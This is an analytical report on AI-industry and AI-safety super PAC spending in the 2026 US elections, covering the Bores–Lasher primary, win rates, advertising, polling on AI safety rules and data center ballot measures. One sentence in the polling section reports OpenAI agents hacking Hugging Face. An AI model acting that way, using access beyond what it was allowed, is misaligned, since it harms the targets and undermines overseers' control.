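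Bores had far more outside support than Lasher but, unlike Lasher, he also faced heavy spending against him. If each dollar spent against him cancelled a dollar spent for him, he would have had a net $11 million to Lasher's $10 million. Advertising doesn't cancel out dollar for dollar, but outside money did not obviously favour either man.

### Why Bores lost

The simplest reading is that the attack worked. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. If the attack persuaded 2,152 people to switch from Bores to Lasher, it changed the winner. That is 2% of the votes cast, and the experiments in primaries that Kalla and Broockman reviewed are compatible with an effect that large.

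But those experiments also apply to the advertisements supporting Bores, on which groups spent more than twice as much as on the attacks. For the AI money as a whole to have hurt him, a dollar spent attacking him must have had at least as much effect as $2.30 spent supporting him. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it is possible, because the attacks started earlier and the last few million dollars of support may have reached voters who had already seen the same message many times.

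Others think the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash "elevated" him to within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). WYSU also concluded that the advertising mostly raised his profile. Calvin's claim about single-digit polling is hard to verify because the published polls begin in February, but it is plausible, since few voters know much about a state legislator from another part of the district.

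Leading the Future's attack may have helped Bores most by prompting its opponents to spend money on him. Public First would probably have spent much less than $13.2 million supporting him without the attack. Larsen also described his own money as a counterweight. If so, Leading the Future's $8.1 million led to a larger sum in support of Bores and to national news coverage that he could not have bought. His final result is consistent with this explanation, but nobody can know how well he would have done if he had not been attacked.

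Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, whereas Fairshake had taken credit for Sherrod Brown's. Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this restraint as an admission that the network had not caused Bores's defeat. The network may also have decided that boasting about its money would anger voters elsewhere.

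A third explanation does not involve AI. Lasher had the support of much of the city's Democratic establishment, including Hochul, Bloomberg and Nadler, for whom he had once worked. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Lasher also represented the Upper West Side, Nadler's political base. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* called it predictable that the contest came down to the legislators from the two sides of Central Park. Prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead in March, when Leading the Future had spent less than a quarter of its eventual total.

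The endorsements alone do not fully explain the result. Lasher was still at 6% in Schoen Cooperman's poll two weeks after Nadler endorsed him, so the endorsement may have mattered only once Bloomberg had paid to publicize it. Bores also had institutional support, including from the city's teachers' union and its largest union of municipal workers. Lasher did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly. The Palantir advertisements may have turned away voters there who would otherwise have supported their local legislator, or those voters may simply have trusted Nadler and Bloomberg.

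Lasher's advantages are enough to explain his four-point win, and the polls and spending figures are consistent with the attack having had no effect. The AI networks together probably made Bores better known and the race closer. It remains possible that the attack kept him from winning a race that the rest of the publicity had made winnable.

### The winner's position on AI

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. When *The New Yorker* asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he could not. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. According to Rogelberg, Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores had.

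The result therefore probably made little difference to how the district's representative will vote on an AI safety bill, but it may have more effect on whether such bills get written. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and had made AI his main subject, so he would probably have drafted bills and recruited cosponsors. Lasher may vote for the same bills without making them a priority. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that one junior member would be unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI law. She thought the networks mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

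Leading the Future's choice of target fits her view. The group spent about $8.1 million against Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, and ran no comparable campaign against a co-sponsor in the same race. If it had wanted to keep supporters of the law out of Congress, it should have opposed both. Attacking only Bores makes more sense as a warning to politicians who might lead on AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described the message in similar terms to Rogelberg, saying that politicians who push for regulation without the industry's input will become targets. Public First replied that such politicians could count on its support.

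### What one race can show

The primary showed that both networks would do roughly what they had promised. Politicians could no longer dismiss Leading the Future's threat as a bluff or doubt that anyone would pay to defend them. They now knew that a politician who wrote a frontier AI law might face about $8 million in attacks, possibly about something other than AI, and receive more than that in support.

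The race does not reveal how many votes either side's money moved. All the voters lived in the same district, the two campaigns overlapped for four months, and there is no similar district without AI spending to compare it with. Even with a complete set of good polls, separating the effects of the attacks, the support, the news coverage and Bloomberg's money would have been hard.

The race also differed from most that members of Congress face. It was a primary for an open seat in a rich and heavily Democratic district, where connections to ICE were especially damaging. Bores had to introduce himself to most of the voters while Think Big was attacking him. A sitting member whom voters already know should be harder to hurt. But few members could expect $19 million in help if the networks were fighting over several seats at once.

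Leading the Future did not run another attack on this scale in the 2026 elections. It would have had little reason to do so whether it believed the attack had frightened other politicians or had wasted $8 million making its target famous.

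## Election results in the other races

In April 2026, Fox News reported that Leading the Future had just had a string of primary wins. In June, after the fight over Bores, Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies were "getting very little in return" for their spending across 35 elections. Both descriptions are fair, because most of the networks' candidates had won but many had been clear favourites.

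By the end of the cycle, AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026).

### How to read a win rate

A group's win rate depends on what counts as a success and which races are included. Citation Needed's *Elections* generally counts a success when a candidate the group supported wins or one it opposed loses. White's *Election results* identifies competitive general election races using the ratings that the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, published in late October. It treats "Toss-up" and "Lean" races as competitive, but not "Likely" or "Solid" ones.

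A group's win rate mostly reflects how it chooses its candidates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group supports 50 candidates, of whom 45 are favourites with a 97% chance of winning and five are in even races. If the group's money has no effect, it should still expect about 46 wins, a rate of 92%. Even if it loses all five close races, its rate should be about 87%. A group that supported only candidates in even races would expect to win half of them if its money also had no effect.

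On election night, White had data on primaries for 88 seats in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent money. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of their dollars went to the winning side. The rates differ because the groups spent small amounts on many races they were likely to win and large amounts on a few riskier ones.

Leading the Future's spending followed the same pattern. The campaigns against Bores and for Darline Graham in South Carolina took 36% of the network's $37.6 million, and the other 48 races received about $500,000 each. The network seems to have spent some of that money in standard amounts. An FEC (2026) filing shows that Think Big spent $555,568.06 on digital advertising for each of two Illinois candidates on the same day in February. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* recorded two more digital purchases of about $556,000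 in May, for Democrats in New Jersey and California. A network trying to change results would normally spend more on closer races.

Cook's ratings describe only the contest between the parties. New York's 12th District was safe for the Democrats in November, but their June primary there was wide open. A tally based only on these ratings would count the most expensive race of the cycle as a safe seat, so primaries need separate treatment.

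### The primaries

The two networks spent $29.4 million on primaries other than the Bores race. Sledge found that most of their primary money went to races where the outcome was in doubt.

In North Carolina's 4th District, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a sitting Democratic congresswoman, according to Citation Needed. Transformer (2026) recorded her as the winner. Public First presumably expected her to favour stronger safeguards, and Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, lists her among the candidates whom "AI skeptic" groups supported most. Because Foushee already held the seat, the money could at most have kept a probable supporter of safety legislation in Congress.

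Chris Gober won the Republican nomination in Texas's 10th District after American Mission spent about $748,000 supporting him. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one of its ads called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. The most closely related claim in the ad was that he supported technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". That fits Leading the Future's general outlook but does not commit him to any position on preemption or testing frontier models.

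Public First spent more in Texas's 35th District, putting $1.49 million through Defending Our Values behind Carlos De La Cruz, who won the Republican runoff in May by 58% to 42%. Rouhandeh also counts him as a candidate of the AI-skeptic groups. A Republican who owed his nomination partly to safety-aligned money could help a bill that needs votes from both parties, although the 16-point margin suggests that he might have won without the money.

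Illinois offers the closest thing to a paired comparison. In February, Think Big bought identical advertising for Melissa Bean in the 8th District and Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd, both Democrats and former House members running in the March primary. Citation Needed reports that Think Big eventually spent $1,138,421 on Bean, who won, and $1,430,036 on Jackson, who lost. Think Big spent more on the candidate who lost, which shows how much the results depended on other things, such as the opponents and the candidates' own histories.

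Bean's views on AI rules are known mainly through her supporters. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and cryptocurrency industries promoted Illinois candidates who they believed would regulate with "a light touch". It concluded that the two industries had "spent big and lost often" in the state.

Jackson's race was also nearly a direct fight between the networks. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported spending about $1 million against him, then amended every item to zero on 7 March. Counts based on its first filings would therefore include spending that, according to the amended filings, never happened.

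The table adds some of the other large House primaries. It is a selection, so the rates that follow from it are rough.

| Network | Primary | Spending | Network's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Illinois 2nd, for Jackson | $1.43 million | Lost |
| Leading the Future | Illinois 8th, for Bean | $1.14 million | Won |
| Leading the Future | Georgia 1st, for Jim Kingston | $0.96 million | Won |
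| Leading the Future | Texas 10th, for Gober | $0.75 million | Won |
| Leading the Future | Texas 19th, for Tom Sell | $0.58 million | Won |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina 1st, for Laurie Buckhout | $0.51 million | Won |
| Public First | North Carolina 4th, for Foushee | $1.6 million | Won |
| Public First | Texas 35th, for De La Cruz | $1.49 million | Won |
| Public First | Alabama 2nd, for Rhett Marques | $0.96 million | Won |
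| Public First | Texas 9th, for Alexandra Mealer and against her opponent | $0.71 million | Won |
| Public First | Texas 33rd, for Colin Allred | $0.40 million | Won |

In these races, Leading the Future won five of its six, with 73% of its money on the winning side. Public First won all five of its races. Including New York's 12th District barely changes the number of wins, but it raises the share of Leading the Future's money spent on the winning side to 89% and lowers Public First's from 100% to 28%.

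The Bores race thus decides which network looks more successful, but it is a poor basis for that judgement. Leading the Future achieved its stated aim of defeating Bores, but the winner held views on AI regulation similar to his, so the group's best result of the year by dollars probably gained it no vote in Congress.

Both networks did better in these primaries than in November, as the research on persuasion predicts. But they also chose which candidates to back. Sell won his runoff by 66% to 34%, and Mealer won hers by 69% to 31%. To account for these margins, advertising would need a far larger effect than any found in the experiments.

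### South Carolina

Darline Graham took her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July 2026. American Mission had spent $374,286 supporting him, according to Citation Needed, and then supported her in the Republican primary runoff and the general election. Building the Future also began supporting her in October.

Published totals for the network's spending on her vary. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported nearly $4.1 million the morning after the election. Stan reported $4.8 million a day later, and the figure in Citation Needed is $5.2 million. Late filings probably explain most of the difference. By any of these totals, this was the most Leading the Future spent on a general election race.

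Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham in South Carolina, which usually elects Republicans comfortably. A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October had shown them tied at 48%.

Graham's opponents used the industry's money against her. Andrews set up a website called "Data Center Darline", and a group supporting Democrats ran an advertisement claiming that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". The spending may therefore have lost Graham some votes as well as winning her some. But she had said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers", two months before Building the Future began advertising, so her opponents could have attacked her on the issue even if the network had spent nothing.

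Rouhandeh argues that Graham attracted so much money because the industry was desperate to keep allies, not because she was an outstanding champion of AI. She had been in the Senate for less than four months and had little record on technology beyond her support for data centers. With her defeat, the industry lost a friendly senator on data centers. It is unknown how she would have voted on testing frontier models.

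### The close races in November

White's list of competitive races called by 4 November includes five in which one of the two networks had spent money at some point in the cycle.

| Network | Race | Spending | Stage | Network's side in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate, for Graham | $5.2 million | Runoff and general | Lost |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina 1st, for Buckhout | $0.5 million | Primary | Lost |
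| Public First | Alabama 2nd, for Marques | $1.0 million | Primary | Lost |
| Public First | Colorado 8th, against Gabe Evans | $0.6 million | General | Won |
| Public First | Nebraska Senate, for Pete Ricketts | $0.3 million | Primary | Won |

Leading the Future spent $5.7 million on two races and was on the losing side in both. Public First spent $1.8 million on three races and was on the winning side in two, which accounted for 47% of the money. Counting only general-election spending, Leading the Future was on the losing side in its one race and Public First was on the winning side in its one race.

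These figures exclude four competitive races that were still uncalled on 4 November. One was Montana's 1st District, where American Mission had spent $877,000 on the Republican Aaron Flint before the June primary. Another was California's 34th, where Leading the Future had announced support for the Democrat Jimmy Gomez. A win in either would raise Leading the Future's win rate but would not offset the amount spent in South Carolina.

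Buckhout and Marques won their nominations but lost in November, so their network's win rate depends on whether success is measured by nominations or general election results. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 attacking Buckhout, whose race was one of the few close general election contests with money from both sides of the debate over AI rules.

### AI money and the swing to the Democrats

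Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Most other Republicans in such races also lost. Republicans lost 11 of the 12 competitive races on White's list. The exception was Nebraska, where Ricketts beat an independent, Dan Osborn, whom Fairshake's network had spent $13.5 million attacking.

Given those results, Leading the Future's record is very weak evidence about the effect of its spending. Two Republicans picked at random from the 12 had an 83% chance of both losing. Public First did better mainly because it opposed a Republican in one of its three races.

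Eight of the 12 Republicans had support from AI super PACs, and seven of those eight lost. The support came from the two networks or from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both. That group spent just over $1 million in Michigan's Senate race, $810,000 in Maine's, $171,000 in Iowa's and $81,000 in Kansas's, and the Republicans it supported lost all four.

White reports no AI support for the other four, who ran for the Senate in Ohio and Texas and for the House in Wisconsin and Colorado. All four lost. Citation Needed also lists two House Republicans in competitive seats, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Mike Lawler of New York, who received direct donations from AI companies' executives or committees but no help from AI super PACs, and both lost. Republicans in these races therefore lost seven of the eight with AI super PAC support and all six without it.

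These numbers show no sign that the money helped or hurt, but they are too small to rule out either effect. The two groups also differ in other ways. Some of the eight had AI support only in their primaries, and Evans, in Colorado, was a target of Public First.

Cryptocurrency money further complicates the comparison. Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money* counts 32 races in which both industries' super PACs spent. In 15 of them, American Mission and the Republican arm of Fairshake's network supported the same candidate, so their effects can't be separated by looking at who won.

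A convincing study would need to compare candidates with and without AI money who were alike in party, experience and expected vote share. If support raised a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, the study would need more than 1,500 supported candidates and as many unsupported ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. Comparing vote shares instead of wins would take fewer races, but still hundreds.

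Election returns can rule out only very large effects of spending. Several million dollars did not win Graham a seat that her party usually wins easily, but the returns cannot show whether she would have lost by more or less if Leading the Future had spent nothing.

### The networks' own accounts

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The South Carolina result was bad for Leading the Future, but Public First treated a national swing as a vote on AI policy, and the same swing defeated its own candidate in Alabama. The network had also put more than half its money into Bores.

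Leading the Future's claim to success rested on the primaries. In April it announced $1.5 million for Kingston, Flint and Chris McGowan of Iowa. Fox News noted that all three were running in reliably Republican districts but faced primary challengers, so outside money could prove decisive. President Trump had endorsed Flint and McGowan but had not yet chosen a candidate in Kingston's race. Kingston therefore had the most to gain from the money, and he won his primary outright.

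Other victories are less impressive. On 19 May, all five candidates with AI super PAC support won, which *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* called a "clean sweep". They included Andy Barr, whom Trump had endorsed for the Senate in Kentucky and who won by 64% to 28%, and Val Hoyle, an Oregon congresswoman who received 78%. Bob Brooks, whom Public First supported in Pennsylvania, won a four-way race with 42%, so the support more plausibly mattered there, although he had been leading the polls before the advertisements began.

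### Why Leading the Future held back

Most of the $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election went to safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' combined direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, although spending in South Carolina in the last days will have raised that share.

Observers had expected more spending. In April, Axios reported that AI super PACs were saving money and preparing for competitive races. In July, when Leading the Future had $31 million in its accounts, Axios wrote that the biggest spending might still be ahead.

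Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a critic of corporate election spending, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The networks cut their spending as anger over data centers and jobs was growing, which supports his view. But fear of public anger does not explain Building the Future's late spending on a tied race.

The network may instead have planned from the start to concentrate on primaries. In a safe seat, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and $500,000 has more effect there than in a Senate race where the parties are spending heavily. Leading the Future was already doing this in April. Public First also spent nearly all its money on primaries, even though its support for stronger rules was closer to public opinion, so public hostility to the industry cannot fully explain the focus on primaries. By the autumn, however,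 Public First had less choice, because its Republican arm had only $632,871 left at the end of September, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

Attacking Democrats in close races also carried a political risk for Leading the Future, which wants allies in both parties. Those seats could decide control of Congress, and the attacks would have angered the party about to win it. This would explain why the group was willing to support Democrats in safe seats but attacked none in the general election, though no one from its network has publicly given this reason.

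Leading the Future may also have been saving its last $20 million for later fights in Congress or for the 2028 elections. The unspent money is weak evidence of this, because a group that had become afraid to spend would also have money left over.

Both networks preferred primaries, and that shared preference probably explains most of the pattern. Public hostility better explains why Leading the Future did not expand into more close races even though it still had $34 million in October.

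## What the advertisements said and what voters thought

Both networks' advertisements often did not mention AI, even as voters turned against it. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for or against candidates, using Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public archive of the advertisements Google carries. Her examples come from searches covering 1 January to 23 October 2026.

In Utah, Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate for Congress, for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both advertisements. Public First's arms also changed what they said about Trump to suit the audience, with one advertisement for Republicans considering Carlos De La Cruz and another for Democrats considering Colin Allred. None of the four advertisements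 mentions AI.

Other examples are blander. News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one advertisement in which Trump vouches for Celeste Maloy and another that praises Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs". The main exceptions came from the fight over Alex Bores, where Think Big first attacked his AI law, then switched to attacking his work for Palantir.

A super PAC network that cares about one policy can praise both opponents and supporters of Trump without being inconsistent. It needs allies in both parties, and will tell each set of voters whatever helps its candidate.

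### What the archives miss

Koltai counts each campaign once, so a video that cost a few hundred dollars counts as much as one that cost hundreds of thousands. Her sample can show what kinds of message the networks used, but it is a poor measure of how often a typical voter heard each one. Google's archive also leaves out broadcast television, mail and text messages.

Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026), an online library of these groups' advertisements, covered ten committees in June. The project says it cannot catalogue all of their digital advertising.

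Paid posts by influencers are even harder to find. Tech Oversight Project (2026) quotes a *Wired* article about an influencer campaign for Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's technological rise as a threat. These posts were about AI, the network's real concern, so a study of candidate advertisements alone will understate how much the network said about it.

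### The candidates' own advertisements

Candidates and parties talked about technology much more than the AI networks did. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found what it calls "tech accountability" messages in 136 races for Congress or governor between July and October. By some estimates, these advertisements cost $60 million. Democrats used such messages in 125 races and Republicans in 28. The project says Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024.

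The researchers searched the captions of television and radio broadcasts, then checked the Google and Meta archives. They acknowledge that their monitoring service misses some stations and all streaming television, and that Google's archive only allows searches by advertiser. They probably missed some races. But a single advertisement was enough to include a race, so technology was not necessarily a major theme in all 136.

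The search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but none for testing AI models or keeping them under control, so the search may have missed messages about AI safety. The researchers did see some candidates warning about AI's dangers, but most of the messages they describe blamed technology companies for high electricity bills or accused Republicans of doing favours for donors.

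Some of these advertisements made an issue of the AI networks' money. One attacked Laurie Buckhout, the North Carolina Republican, for having an AI super PAC's support. In South Carolina, the advertisement about Darline Graham, the industry's candidate, said data centers were bankrolling her "so they get no regulations", according to Rouhandeh. Her opponents were therefore linking her election to AI rules.

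The project argues that campaigns test their messages before spending heavily on them, so the 125 Democratic campaigns that used this message must have had good evidence that it worked. This is reasonable, but campaigns also copy each other and follow their party's advice. The project also wants Democrats to keep using the message.

### What silence about AI implies

Most of the two networks' candidate advertising was about subjects other than AI, such as prescription drugs, so it could not have changed what voters think about AI, the last of the four routes to influence. It could still have changed who won, and members of Congress could still have feared it.

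A candidate who wins after such a campaign has no mandate on AI. Voters who chose Gober because he was a "MAGA warrior" were not telling him what to do about preemption, nor were Allred's voters telling him what to do about testing frontier models. But both men and their colleagues could learn from FEC filings who had paid for the advertisements. The colleagues might conclude that a network would help or attack them using any subject that swayed voters.

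Leading the Future and Public First both ran advertisements that didn't mention AI. A simple explanation for both is that voters cared more about other things. The unpopularity of Leading the Future's position may also be part of the reason for its choice, but it doesn't explain Public First's, because Public First's position was popular.

### Concern about AI and support for safety rules

Two independent polls asked about AI in detail in the last week of September 2026. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*,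 2026).

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What US companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
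| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

The last two answers on speed and the figure for human control come from the AP's own story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Majorities in both parties said that AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view.

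Other polls from that autumn had similar results. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted new AI regulations and thought neither Congress nor the Trump administration was taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported similar pessimism in a survey by Ipsos for ABC and *The Washington Post*.

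Quinnipiac also polled registered voters that month, and 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). In the invented example of 60 members deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill, each gained 2 points from voters by sponsoring it. These polls suggest that the gain is real, but they don't measure how large it is, because a voter can prefer stricter guardrails and still choose a candidate based on petrol prices.

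The late September polls followed months of alarming news. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the Quinnipiac results, mentions OpenAI agents hacking the company Hugging Face in July and Anthropic's chief executive promising to slow down. Yet 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March, before those events.

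Candidate advertising is unlikely to have shaped national opinion on AI. The two networks spent in fewer than 70 races, often on advertisements that did not mention AI. If Build American AI's issue campaigns had any effect, it was too small to stop large majorities from favouring safety rules.

### How the wording changes the answers

Quinnipiac's question about safety standards included one drawback, slower development, which makes the 86% more impressive. It omitted the drawback that Leading the Future stresses, losing ground to China. In the same poll, 69% thought it important for the United States to stay ahead of China, and Bloomberg reported that it was unclear how respondents ranked the two goals. AP-NORC's results give a partial answer, since about 80% of its respondents rated human control of AI as extremely or very important, while slightly less than half said the same about competing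 with China.

"Independent safety standards" could also describe several different laws. Someone who answered yes might accept either the licensed private evaluators in the FRONTIER Act or the government testing in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The proposals in a July survey were closer to the second bill. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test of AI developers' products. Supporters may still disagree about which agency should run the test or whether it should be able to block a release.

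Respondents did not have to choose between state and federal rules in any of these questions. Someone who wants the government to keep AI under human control might want Congress to do it, or the states, or both. The large majorities for regulation are therefore compatible with both Leading the Future's case for a single national standard and Public First's objection to giving up state laws in exchange for a weak national standard.

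The polls provide more evidence about attitudes to AI executives than about attitudes to their campaign donations. In Quinnipiac's poll, 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, and 74% had little or none. The industry's support could therefore plausibly embarrass a candidate. This distrust applies to Anthropic's executives as much as to OpenAI's, which may be why Bores's rivals brought up Anthropic. But voters who distrust a donor won't necessarily change their vote because of a donation.

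Polls that an interested group commissions or promotes deserve more suspicion. The rival networks' polls in the Bores race differed by nine points on his support within the same week. Anthropic justified its first donation with a poll in which 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. That figure is close to Quinnipiac's 71% for stricter guardrails, so here the independent evidence supports the interested party. Wording and sample seem to matter more when polls ask which party people trust:

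| Poll | Who answered | Subject | Democrats' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Adults | AI | 2 points |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Registered voters | AI | 13 points |
| Hart Research, promoted by Climate Power | Battleground voters | Data centers | 21 points |

The last figure comes from NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), and Climate Power is an advocacy group. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. In the Quinnipiac poll, 13% said there was "no difference", an answer Quinnipiac recorded only when respondents volunteered it. People who distrusted both parties may have picked one when Quinnipiac asked them to choose, which would explain some of the gap.

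### Data centers on the ballot

Voters' anger was clearest about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In the UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 65% of 1,000 respondents opposed an AI data center in their community and 11% supported one. Republicans opposed it by 52% to 18%. Quinnipiac found 72% opposed later in September, up from 65% in March. UMass may have found less opposition than Quinnipiac because it let respondents answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and about a quarter did.

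On 3 November, 41 local measures concerning data centers were on ballots in ten states. All but one went against the data centers, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. They took several forms:

- Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centers outright.
- Four more Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power.
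- Illinois voters backed moratoriums and restrictions, or rejected advisory questions that favoured data centers.
- A Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.
- Nevada voters rejected a proposal to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centers. Because a "yes" vote restricted data centers in some places and allowed them in others, Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), sorts every outcome into "restrict" or "allow". It includes both advisory questions and binding bans, which have very different legal effects.

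The 40 results are strong evidence of opinion in the places that voted, but those places are not a random sample of the country. Residents usually get such a question onto the ballot because a developer wants to build nearby or they fear one will. The national polls are a better guide to opinion elsewhere, and they also show opposition, though by smaller margins.

The vote was much more about land and utilities than about AI models. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, noise and the size of the sites. In the Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites, opponents mainly gave environmental and quality-of-life reasons. Some of UMass's respondents mentioned a general distrust of AI and its industry, so the subjects overlap a little. But a resident worried about the water supply would have the same complaint about an ordinary cloud computing data centre, and testing AI models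 for dangerous behaviour would not address it.

### How highly voters ranked each worry

People who dislike AI often mix their reasons together. When Rick Claypool complained to Sledge about data centers, he also complained about AI systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". A member of Congress deciding whether to sponsor an evaluation bill needs to know how much of that anger comes from the fear that AI could kill everyone.

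In AP-NORC's poll, roughly 80% wanted the government to make jobs a priority, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. But respondents could rate any number of goals as very important, and few people would call human control of AI unimportant, so questions like this measure agreement better than they measure priorities.

When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fear of loss of control is therefore common, but less common than fear of misuse. Some evaluation bills cover both, since tests can check for help with biological weapons as well as for attempts to escape oversight, and a sponsor of such a bill would probably win more support by talking about misuse.

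Only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, according to *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report by the progressive polling project Navigator Research. That was more than double the share in December but far behind the cost of living and jobs. If their worries split between misuse and autonomous agents as those of Quinnipiac's respondents did, about 5% of Americans made AI a priority and worried mainly about agents acting on their own. The true figure may be higher, because people who care most about AI may also be more worried about losing control of it.

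Election-day surveys found the same order. About four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined. The sample was unusually large, at about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, according to PBS News' breakdown of the vote by demographic group.

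Data centers mattered more to voters than AI safety could have been expected to. In the exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most opponents of a local data center voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so the issue did not outweigh party for them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, but many other Democrats also won that night.

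Members of Congress can respond to this anger without regulating frontier models. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had welcomed data centers to the state as lieutenant governor. As opinion changed, he sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the electrical grid upgrades that AI data centers require, according to Rouhandeh. Sherrod Brown, who defeated him, still called him "the face of data centers".

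## The legislative record: what the safety bills required and how far they got

By 4 December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had passed a bill on testing frontier models or keeping them under human control. The first proposal, in September 2025, would have had the government test models and report to Congress. Fourteen months later, three members of the House proposed putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting a federal agency limit how quickly those companies improve their models.

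### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as New York's RAISE Act. Developers would have to take part in a new Department of Energy evaluation program before releasing these systems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this obligation with companies' earlier voluntary commitments.

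According to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive account of the bill by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI, developers would have to give the department their training data and the model's architecture and weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A developer that released a covered system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. A year of fines at that minimum would total $365 million, just under 4% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue.

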